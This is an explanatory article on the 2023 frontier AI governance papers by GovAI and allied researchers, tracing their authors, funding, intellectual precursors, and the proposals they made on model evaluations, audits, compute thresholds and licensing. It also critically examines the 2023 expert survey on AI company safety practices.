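# The Frontier AI Governance Papers of 2023: What They Proposed and How They Were Written So Fast

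## Who wrote the papers, and why governments suddenly wanted them

The frontier AI governance papers of 2023 are about how companies should test their most capable artificial intelligence models and how governments should regulate them. Most came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit then in Oxford, working with people at allied institutes and at the AI companies. Three papers had the most influence. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey of 51 experts on the safety practices AI companies should follow. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published thirteen days later, proposed that developers test models for the ability and the tendency to cause very large-scale harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023),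 a white paper published in July, described how a government might regulate the most capable models, possibly going as far as requiring a licence.

All three papers appeared within eight weeks, between 11 May and 6 July 2023, and together they have 42 authors. Policy research is seldom produced that quickly. The authors may have done most of the thinking years before and needed only an occasion to publish, or they may have improvised because governments had begun to ask questions that very few people could answer. The explanation may also differ from paper to paper.

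### Terms the papers rely on

A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and that they or their customers can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are familiar examples. In training they mostly learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), yet they can also translate, write code and answer questions. This breadth is a problem for regulators because one model can underlie many products, and a rule aimed at a particular use may miss a danger in the model itself.

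"Frontier" models are the most capable AI models, but usage varied. Anderljung and colleagues reserved the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which officials wrote for Britain's November 2023 summit, defined frontier AI by capability and generality, without reference to danger. Schuett and colleagues instead wrote about "AGI labs", companies whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also applied the label to Microsoft and Meta.

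Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the usual kind of language model there is a rule of thumb,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A developer can work this figure out before training starts, when nobody can test the model because it does not exist yet. Largely for that reason compute appeals to regulators, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount of it as a first way to pick out the models that rules should cover.

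Model evaluation means testing a model to learn its properties. By 2023 researchers were already testing models for racial and gender bias, truthfulness and toxic language, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to also cover abilities such as breaking into computer systems. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as an attacker would, and record what works. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider examines a model or a company and judges its safety. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished this from giving outside researchers access to a model, since those researchers may explore whatever interests them and don't have to judge its safety. They also acknowledged that the supply of auditors was underdeveloped.

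### GovAI and its allies

GovAI traces its work to a research group on the global politics of AI that began at Yale in 2016. A programme at Oxford followed in 2017. By GovAI's account, the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. GovAI became independent of the university in 2021, partly because Dafoe was moving to a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and the centre's standing at the university depended on him. GovAI's staff had already been weighing the advantages of a nonprofit.

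Most of GovAI's research had been fairly foundational, but that began to change in 2022. On 1 August, four months before ChatGPT's release, *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung, 2022) said the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI labs should do in the next few years. It named the US, UK and EU governments as the main audience, alongside the labs. The decision to write for policymakers therefore came before the rush, which suggests that the 2023 papers weren't purely improvised. This is limited evidence, because setting up a team in August 2022 was a long way from having finished proposals in May 2023.

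The money came from philanthropy. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By July 2022 it had given GovAI nearly $3 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a little over $600,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page. GovAI said after leaving Oxford that it accepted no money from private companies. It spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*. The same report lists an advisory board that included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. GovAI has since grown to 40 full-time staff and $11.9 million in expenses, according to its *Annual Report 2025*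 (2026).

Four other organisations appear on the author lists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, studies threats that could end civilisation. The Center for a New American Security is a Washington think tank that works mostly on defence and foreign policy. The Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit, had an evaluations team that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release.

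### From ChatGPT to the requests for comment

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its *Progress Report*, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley called the release a turning point that moved the promise and perils of AI from hypothetical debate into mainstream discussion. That December, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reported that industry insiders expected GPT-4 could arrive as soon as 2023.

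Some of the later authors were at work by then, and in February 2023 they held an online session on what became the subject of the evaluation paper. Jade Leung of OpenAI and Anne le Roux, a founding member of the independent GovAI, also helped organise a one-day workshop that month on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Both events came before GPT-4's release and all the official requests described below.

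GPT-4 followed on 14 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit listed as a funder in GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No lab paused, but the letter helped make extreme risk from AI front-page news and a topic for legislators. A week after the letter, the British government published a white paper on regulating AI. EU negotiators were arguing over how far the draft AI Act should cover general-purpose models.

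Things then moved quickly in Washington. In April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. GovAI was running its survey at the time, from 26 April to 8 May, and the paper came out three days after the survey closed. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. Later that month the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also asked for public comments, on national priorities for AI, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

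GovAI researchers answered both requests. Their reply to the White House, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), drew on all three of the main papers and recommended much the same duties for developers as the white paper, plus cybersecurity standards. They dated the reply 7 July, the day after the white paper appeared, but cited the white paper as "forthcoming", so they had evidently been preparing the two side by side. The White House had allowed only about six weeks for replies, which was very little time to start and finish a paper with 24 authors and a workshop on a draft. The white paper was therefore probably under way before the White House asked, though work on it could still have begun that spring, after GPT-4.

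In its annual report, GovAI called 2023 "the moment we had spent years preparing for". But in the same report its director, Ben Garfinkel, observed that the high-level policy options were still hazy and that concrete proposals were in short supply. His remark is perhaps more telling, because annual reports are written partly for donors, which gives GovAI a reason to stress its foresight. GovAI produced more than 60 pieces between January 2023 and March 2024, roughly one a week. They included papers by Lewis Ho and colleagues on international institutions, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues on open release, and by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on cloud providers. The table lists these with the three main papers and the reply to the White House.

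| Date in 2023 | Authors | Subject |
|--|--|--|
| 11 May | Schuett and colleagues | Expert survey on company safety practices |
| 24 May | Shevlane and colleagues | Testing models for extreme risks |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | White paper on regulating frontier AI |
| 7 July | Schuett and colleagues | Reply to the White House request |
| July | Ho and colleagues | International institutions for advanced AI |
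| September | Seger and colleagues | Open release of highly capable models |
| October | Egan and Heim | Customer checks by cloud computing providers |

### Whose names are on the papers

The survey's seven authors all worked at GovAI, so it fits the common description of these as think tank papers. The evaluation paper by Shevlane and colleagues fits it poorly, since 13 of its 21 authors worked at AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Two others worked at GovAI, and the rest came from universities, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alignment Research Center. The authors also included Paul Christiano, the Alignment Research Center's founder, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning.

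The white paper falls somewhere in between. Eight of its 24 authors list an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation: four list OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. One of the four at OpenAI, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, lists it after three posts in Toronto. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Four authors list GovAI, some alongside a university or another think tank.

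Counting names is a crude measure, though. Anderljung and colleagues warn that, with so large a group, an author does not necessarily endorse every claim, and that nobody signed on behalf of an employer. Some may have contributed by giving detailed feedback or attending the workshop on the draft. The more informative contribution notes list three people as having made a significant contribution that included writing and research: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, both then at OpenAI. Company employees therefore probably did a larger share of the drafting than eight names in 24 would suggest. Critics later asked whether such ties had shaped the proposals.

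The three papers also share many authors. Seven people signed both the evaluation paper and the white paper: Anderljung, Leung, Ho, Shahar Avin, Noam Kolt, Divya Siddarth and Jess Whittlestone. Only Anderljung signed all three. Toby Shevlane, Dafoe, Clark and Garfinkel gave feedback on the white paper without signing it, and four of its authors (Joslyn Barnhart, Miles Brundage, Eric Horvitz and Jonas Schuett) had commented on the evaluation paper. People writing one paper could easily get reviews from people writing the next, and this must account for some of the speed.

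At least six of the 19 company authors on the two papers also had ties to GovAI. Dafoe had founded it. Leung had helped found and lead it before she went to OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Team* page. Shevlane, the evaluation paper's lead author, had published with Dafoe as part of GovAI's programme. GovAI's report for 2020 lists Barnhart, who was at Google DeepMind by 2023, as a visiting senior researcher, and O'Keefe and Brundage as affiliates at a time when both already worked for OpenAI. The group includes the evaluation paper's first and last authors and all three company employees among the white paper's six lead authors.

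This makes it hard to distinguish what the companies wanted from what GovAI thought. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have steered GovAI's agenda, or GovAI alumni may have brought that agenda into the companies, and the author lists are consistent with both.

Le Roux left GovAI for Anthropic in early 2023, and Emma Bluemke, who co-wrote the survey, later did the same. Schuett had advised the British government on AI regulation and interned on Google DeepMind's policy team. Anderljung had spent part of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister.

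This group had also written together before. In 2020, Brundage and other OpenAI researchers led a report on how AI developers could make their claims verifiable. Three of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers and another six were GovAI affiliates.

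## What the network had worked out before the demand came, 2016 to April 2023

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018), the group's first large joint report, considered how criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might use AI over the following five years. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier, where AI researchers met specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Six of its 26 authors later signed at least one of the three main papers of 2023: Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Sebastian Farquhar.

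Much of their argument was about the labour an attack requires. A fraudster has to choose between writing convincing personal emails to a few people and sending millions the same crude message, which will fool hardly anyone. AI could remove this trade-off by writing the personal emails. The authors expected familiar attacks to take less work and become more common, new kinds of attack to become possible, and attacks to be better targeted and harder to trace. They left out accidents and the pressure on competing developers to cut corners, so their subject was narrower than that of the 2023 papers.

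Several remedies that Brundage and colleagues discussed came back in 2023. They recommended that AI developers use red teaming extensively, as computer security firms already did. They asked whether researchers should assess the risks of sensitive work before publishing it, and whether a provider could let customers use a model without handing it over. They also raised protections for whistleblowers and the monitoring of hardware, talent, code and data. Most of these were topics for further research, and on openness they said they were not proposing a specific solution. They doubted that restricting code would be enough, since some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal it.

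Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which followed in August 2018, was even further from a set of policies. He wrote it for researchers choosing what to work on, and it contained very little that a government could have enacted at the time. He divided the field into the technical landscape (what AI might be able to do, and how soon), the politics of AI (how companies, governments and the public might compete or cooperate over it) and ideal governance (what institutions people would want if they could cooperate).

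### Audits, red teams and government monitoring

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on verifiable claims, was closer to practice. By then more than 80 organisations had published AI principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether a company was following its own. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wanted developers to make claims specific enough to be proved false and to supply evidence for them. They made ten recommendations, covering institutions, software and hardware. Eleven of the report's 59 authors went on to sign one of the three main papers.

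Their fullest institutional proposal was for third-party audits. Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, including personal data and details that would help someone misuse a system, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. An auditor could get round this by examining the material under secure conditions and then judging whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy or fairness were accurate. The results might be public even where the evidence was not. Brundage and colleagues described four ways to organise this:

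- an independent body audits developers, with government-backed powers to impose sanctions
- government agencies carry out the audits themselves
- private expert organisations do the work
- developers audit themselves and publish some of the results

They also considered who would pay for audits and how to give auditors reasons to be honest with the public as well as agreeable to the client. A licence for auditors might help with the second problem, but they doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. Another possibility was a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the level of safety it wants and private organisations compete to design and run the oversight. They recommended a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits, and acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems.

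The 2020 paper also recommended that companies run red-team exercises and share their tools and methods, because the people who build a system often fail to anticipate how it can go wrong or how an attacker might use it. It recommended that companies share more information about AI incidents, including through channels set up jointly with others, and that at least one lab measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project. The measurement was meant to make claims about computing power easier to compare, rather than to decide which models to regulate.

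The 2020 examples included self-driving cars, medical systems, search engines and machine translation, and the authors said they were unsure which claims were most important to verify. So by 2023 the idea of an audit was well developed, but nobody had yet written a list of what auditors should look for in a very capable language model.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments kept falling behind partly because they lacked detailed and timely information about AI. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, doing some of the work themselves and paying outside researchers for the rest. One of the simpler exercises was to count research publications by country, to see where a nation was strong or weak.

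Whittlestone and Clark warned that without this capacity, companies could deploy harmful technology while governments lacked the tools to respond. Measurement gives officials information they can use to regulate, and it can begin before anyone agrees on the rules, though it doesn't by itself give a government the power to stop a release. Whittlestone and Clark both co-wrote the evaluation paper two years later.

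### Controlling access, capabilities and chips

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave a proper answer to the 2018 question of how to let people use a model without giving it to them. It pointed out that software can be a tool people use remotely as well as information they copy. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, alter it and strip out its safeguards. The developer can instead keep the model on its own servers, so that users send in requests and get back only the output. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 this way since 2020.

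For structured access to work, the developer must restrict what people can do with the model and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane favoured cloud services because they help with both. But a developer can only withhold a dangerous capability if it knows the model has it. Shevlane's next big paper, the evaluation paper of May 2023, was about how to detect such capabilities.

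Researchers at Anthropic had meanwhile explained why this might be difficult. Deep Ganguli and colleagues, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), set two findings side by side. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly as

$$L(C) \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the training compute and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a typical estimate at the time, ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%. Developers could therefore predict that a larger model would be better overall. What they couldn't predict was which particular skills it would have. Small versions of GPT-3 almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, for example, while the largest version got about 80% of such sums right. If harmful skills can also appear abruptly, a developer has to test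 each new model, because tests of the previous one don't settle the matter.

In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, two more papers considered restrictions. One of them, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* by Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, asked when it is worth limiting what AI systems can do or who can use them. Anderljung and Hazell broke each misuse into the steps that lead to harm. In a phishing attack, the attacker needs a way to write the emails, the emails have to get past the filters, and the victim has to fall for them. Better filters or warnings may stop the attack without any limit on the model. Restrictions also tend to obstruct legitimate users, sometimes more than they obstruct criminals. Anderljung and Hazell concluded that limits on capabilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene.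 They applied this test to predicting new toxins, creating harmful images and automating phishing.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model, described how to check compliance if one government banned certain kinds of large training run, or two governments agreed to. An inspector could do this without seeing every developer's secrets. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove how the model in the snapshot was trained. Authorities would track sales of the chips so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

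Large training runs use thousands of chips for weeks, which means the inspector can work from a sample. If a fraction $f$ of all the chips hold evidence of a forbidden run and the inspector checks $s$ chips at random, the chance of missing it is about

$$(1-f)^s$$

If 1% of the chips hold such evidence, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The difficulty is meeting the assumptions behind this, especially secure chip software and a reliable register of chip owners. Shavit presented these as narrower technical problems still to be solved. He later signed the white paper, whose proposals did not require solutions to them.

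### Little agreement on what to ask for

By spring 2023, members of the network had written about most of the tools that appear in the summer papers. But the people best placed to know said repeatedly that the network had not agreed on which tools to recommend.

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and had found very little consensus, even on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely. He suspected there might be less consensus than a few years before.

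This deserves a lot of weight because Open Philanthropy had been making grants in AI governance since about 2015 and had struggled to spend money there as quickly as it wanted, which gave Muehlhauser a strong reason to find goals worth funding. But he wanted goals that looked clearly good for humanity's very long-term future and would do a great deal of good per dollar. A rule that companies should test their models might have struck him as sensible without meeting that standard. One reader replied that hardly anyone seemed to have tried the ordinary methods, such as listing plausible goals or planning for different scenarios.

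In the meantime, Muehlhauser advised people to prepare themselves. They could spend years earning credibility in governments or leading AI companies, so that they would be useful in a future "crunch time" when the most important decisions would be made. He guessed that this period, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The network could place people close to decisions well before it knew what they should argue for. Open Philanthropy had set up a Technology Policy Fellowship for people interested in American policy careers, including those who knew little about how policy is made. Anderljung's 2022 secondment to the Cabinet Office fits the same approach, though GovAI had its own reasons for wanting experience in government.

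In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird surveyed people in the field to find out what they did agree on. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the study, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from Rethink Priorities, the think tank where they worked. They invited 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance focused on the long-term future, and 107 replied. An "intermediate goal" was more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but less specific than a particular project. An equivalent in global health, they explained, would be developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

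The survey had 53 such goals. Respondents rated, from −3 to +3, how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. They also said how likely further research or debate was to change their minds. The survey also covered their overall plan, their own suggestions for goals, the level of risk they saw and when they expected transformative AI.

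Aird went through the results in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Some of the most popular goals were:

- better security and monitoring of very large computing clusters worldwide
- more American or British government spending on security features in AI chips
- a stronger belief among staff at the leading companies that advanced AI poses serious risks
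- better coordination between those companies
- a lower chance of war between great powers

Liability for AI products and a better database of AI incidents were also fairly popular. Several respondents who suggested their own goals proposed support for third-party auditing organisations. General government funding for AI research was unpopular, presumably because many respondents thought it would speed up the technology without making it safer.

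People's scores for the same goal typically differed by about 1.3 points, roughly the gap between being a little excited about it and being moderately excited. Aird took this as a fair amount of agreement on individual goals. But the average respondent was quite open to changing their mind, and Aird's general impression was that people disagreed a good deal, particularly about how much weight each overall plan deserved.

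The plans varied widely. Some respondents hoped for an international regime to monitor and enforce limits on dangerous AI, a little like the one for nuclear weapons. Others thought the United States and its allies should use their influence to prevent unsafe development. A third group hoped companies would agree on good practices that a standards body would adopt and governments would eventually make law. The summer papers took a similar route. Some respondents also supported letting one company build a safe and very capable system that could help end the danger, and some supported muddling through with many partial safeguards.

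A measure that helps one of these plans can damage another. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, just as the survey was starting. Aird thought this probably strengthened an American-led approach but made an international agreement harder by raising tensions. Early government attention could likewise get in the way of companies that were still working out good practice. He said the field had a portfolio of candidate plans rather than a single one, in various states of detail, and that the portfolio was good enough for some people to start acting on.

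The survey asked people what a funder should pay for, not what a government should require. It left out most field-building goals because they were fairly obviously useful. One critic thought polling was the wrong method and wanted someone to reason backwards from the desired outcome. The timing is useful here because almost all the answers predate ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities staff later said this made the results look dated, since ChatGPT and the events that followed had opened policy opportunities that the survey hadn't considered.

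Aird was helping to lead a team of about eight people, which he thought made up around a tenth of everyone working on the subject. A little over three years earlier, he had been teaching mathematics in a secondary school.

### The 443 ideas

The same team was also trying to write down every policy idea it could find. "This hasn't been done," Aird said, and he thought nobody had got round to it because of the size of the field. Abi Olvera began collecting ideas in mid-2022 and had 443 by early 2023. Most concerned what the US government might do in the next five to ten years to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Many came from private Google Docs and correspondence, and others from public reports. The two largest sources were the survey on intermediate goals and a database kept by the group GCR Policy. As Olvera asked the owners of the private lists for permission, people told her about more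 lists.

The 443 policy ideas in the collection were very uneven. Each had rough ratings, from very low to very high, for its likely impact, its feasibility, how specific it was and how confident the rater felt about the impact. Most of the ratings were quick, and some were Olvera's guesses at what an idea's author would have said. No rating covered the harm an idea might do, and some entries were duplicates. Olvera warned that including an idea did not mean anyone endorsed it, and that some might well do more harm than good.

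The database had a special view for researchers that showed promising ideas that still needed to be worked out. It picked out ideas with fairly high expected impact and feasibility but too little detail, or too little confidence in the rating.

Most of it was also hidden from the public. Olvera gave access mainly to people already working in the field, and kept a more restricted version for ideas that weren't ready to circulate. The reasons included protecting privacy, avoiding bad publicity and preventing people from misunderstanding an idea or acting on one that few in the field supported. Räuker and Aird also shared their results only on request at first. They later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because they had hit the limit on how many people could share it.

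An outsider searching for published proposals in early 2023 would therefore have seen less than people inside the network, such as Anderljung and Emma Bluemke, who both worked on GovAI's expert survey and gave feedback on the database project. The published material remained scattered. *AI policy ideas*, an online reading list last updated on 10 July 2023, referred readers to the 2018 and 2020 reports, the intermediate-goals survey, the new white paper and "various private lists and works in progress".

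### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

On 17 April 2023, Muehlhauser returned to the question he had found so hard two years earlier. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) listed measures that he now thought would probably help. He wrote that much had changed, and that many people had been asking him for such ideas after the recent advances in AI. The demand had therefore reached Open Philanthropy by mid-April, a month before Sam Altman testified to the Senate.

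None of the ideas were original, by his own account. He was also on the board of Anthropic, though he held no shares in the company and it did not pay him, and he stressed that he was speaking for neither Anthropic nor Open Philanthropy. Several of the twelve reappeared within three months:

| Idea in April 2023 | Where it reappeared |
|--|--|
| Strict testing of frontier models, partly by an independent auditor | Expert survey, evaluation paper, white paper |
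| A licence to develop frontier models | White paper, as a possible further step |
| Extra protection against theft, including during training | Expert survey, evaluation paper, reply to the White House |
| Compulsory reporting of certain AI incidents | Expert survey and evaluation paper, as a practice for developers |

The match on testing is especially close. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *New Survey*, a summary of their findings, that independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities were among the practices that drew overwhelming support in May.

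Muehlhauser was writing about "frontier AI models" three months before the white paper made the phrase its subject. He meant models with highly general capabilities above some threshold or, more simply, models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. His example threshold was the amount of compute $1 billion could buy at the time. If an Nvidia A100 chip cost $2 an hour to rent and performed $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, $1 billion would have bought about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, some 700 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The white paper later suggested the same kind of threshold, although Muehlhauser introduced his for export controls.

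Some of his other ideas were more drastic. He wanted the government to track advanced chips, license large clusters of them and require security features that could limit how people used the chips or shut them down remotely. He also suggested a power switch for large data centres that would work without a network connection. These hardware measures were much less prominent in the three main papers, though Janet Egan and Lennart Heim wrote about the related subject of cloud computing in October. His list also included clearer liability for developers, an antitrust exemption for work on safety, and public money for research on security and on making AI systems behave as intended.

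The economist Tyler Cowen objected strongly, arguing that the chip requirements amounted to a surveillance society for computers and would drive activity underground. He complained that nobody had properly modelled the fears behind them, and wondered whether the limits on access to models would mean a ban on open-source AI. Muehlhauser had said that his post shouldn't convince anyone, since it left out most of his reasoning. But some of Cowen's questions were about what the measures would require, and the list didn't have enough detail to answer them. Muehlhauser hadn't specified who would issue a licence to develop a frontier model, or what a developer would have to show to get one. He said experts had begun to draft details for most of the ideas, but as far as he knew none was ready to put into practice.

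## May 2023: the survey of experts on what AI companies should do

On 26 April 2023, nine days after Muehlhauser posted his twelve ideas for the US government, Schuett and colleagues at GovAI sent 92 experts a longer list of things AI companies might do and asked how much they agreed with each. Fifty-one replied, a response rate of 55.4%, which is high for a survey of AI experts.

The survey used purposive sampling, not random sampling. The authors chose sectors first (AI companies, universities, civil society and a mixed group that included government and consulting firms), then organisations in each sector, then people in each organisation, and finally added some experts who worked elsewhere. They judged expertise by such things as publications and jobs, and also considered who was likely to be available. This method makes sense when only a few people know a subject well, but it gives no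 statistical basis for generalising from the 51 respondents to anyone else.

The list had 50 statements about what "AGI labs should" do. Schuett and colleagues took them from four places: things companies already did, such as assessing risks before a release; things a company had said it would do, such as OpenAI's plan to commission outside audits; proposals in the research literature; and conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents had to answer 30 and could skip the other 20. They answered on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), or chose "I don't know". The researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand and published their code and data, but withheld the demographic data and written comments to keep respondents anonymous.

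The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Someone who responded to all 50 statements in that time had about 13 seconds to read and rate each one.

On 5 May, 21 people on the invitation list joined the seven authors for an hour-long online workshop. The authors used it partly to remind people to fill in the survey, but mainly to discuss what stood in the way of agreed best practices. According to Schuett and colleagues, participants said there were no good criteria yet for judging an audit or a test for dangerous capabilities. They expected that a company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same, and that lawyers might worry about antitrust law or about a written risk assessment being used as evidence in a lawsuit. They also asked how outsiders could examine a model without exposing sensitive information, a question companies and auditors were still arguing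 about in late 2026.

### What the experts agreed on

For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should follow it, and 4.6% disagreed. The mean rating was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Five practices had the highest means, and 98% of respondents agreed with each of them:

- assessing a model's risks before deploying it
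- testing it for dangerous capabilities, such as a talent for manipulating people
- commissioning third-party audits before deployment
- restricting who can use the model and how
- commissioning outside red teams

With 51 respondents, 98% means all but one. Two more practices also reached 98%: monitoring how people use a deployed system, and checking research for possible harms before publishing it.

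Respondents disagreed most (16.2%) with the statement that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any that already exist. The next highest share, 15.4%, disagreed with letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise a model before deployment. Disagreement was 13.7% both for treating a significant update like a new model and for a rule against open-sourcing powerful models, meaning publishing them for anyone to download, unless the developer can show that this is safe enough. These percentages represent very few people. The statements on capability jumps and rival labs were optional, and their percentages work out to six of 37 and six of 39 respondents. Seven of the 51 objected to the limit on open-sourcing. The only practice without majority support was notifying other labs before a deployment, which about 42% favoured.

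Company staff agreed with the list more than anyone else did. Their mean rating was 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. But their enthusiasm varied with the subject:

| Practice | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|--|--|--|--|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other labs scrutinise a model before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
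| Notify a government body before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people whom the model will harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Company staff also supported pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities less strongly than other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9). So they liked scrutiny by fellow researchers but were less keen on having to stop or on telling the government. This pattern is only suggestive, because the groups were small and none of the differences on single practices was statistically significant.

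The overall gap between company staff and the others did pass a significance test, but the test is weaker than it looks. The authors used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often one ranks higher. The count, $U$, can't exceed the number of pairs:

$$U \le n_1 n_2$$

There were 25 respondents from companies and 13 from universities, so comparing people could give a $U$ of at most 325, but Schuett and colleagues report 325,295. They must have compared individual ratings, about 45 from each person. Ratings from the same person aren't independent, since some people agree with most things, and treating them as independent makes the gap between the two groups look more certain than it is.

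Respondents also suggested 50 practices missing from the list, including protecting whistleblowers, testing models during training as well as afterward, and reporting how well a model can automate AI research. Two people wanted a "merge-and-assist" clause, in which a company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that is close to building AGI safely.

### How much the consensus proves

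Muehlhauser, who had found hardly any consensus on policy goals in 2021, was one of the respondents. His finding and the survey's could both be correct. People in the field disagreed about strategy, for example whether to aim for an international treaty or an American lead, but most of the 50 practices, such as testing models, are compatible with either.

The other explanation is that GovAI mostly surveyed people in its own circle. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, while none listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Eleven of the 33, including Toby Shevlane, also signed the evaluation paper or the white paper within the next two months. So some of the 98% of experts who backed testing for dangerous capabilities were about to publish that proposal themselves. Among the 33, Robert Trager worked at GovAI. Muehlhauser and Holden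 Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, and Carl Shulman advised it.

The authors acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. They also regretted the absence of people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have long managed the risk of rare disasters. But they thought the small sample mattered less than it seemed, because their 92 invitees were a large share of the leading people in a small field. That is a fair defence of the survey as a measure of opinion in the field, though it doesn't show that those opinions were right.

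Two reviewers made similar points in May 2025 for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Both rated the paper highly and thought it useful for policy, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), which also discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second review. In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first reviewer, who was anonymous, worried that safety-minded people were over-represented and that agreement in the abstract might reveal little about what happens in practice. The reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The second reviewer noticed a circularity in the design, because some statements came from what companies already did or planned to do, and many of the people asked whether companies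 should do these things were company staff. This could explain part of the higher average among company staff.

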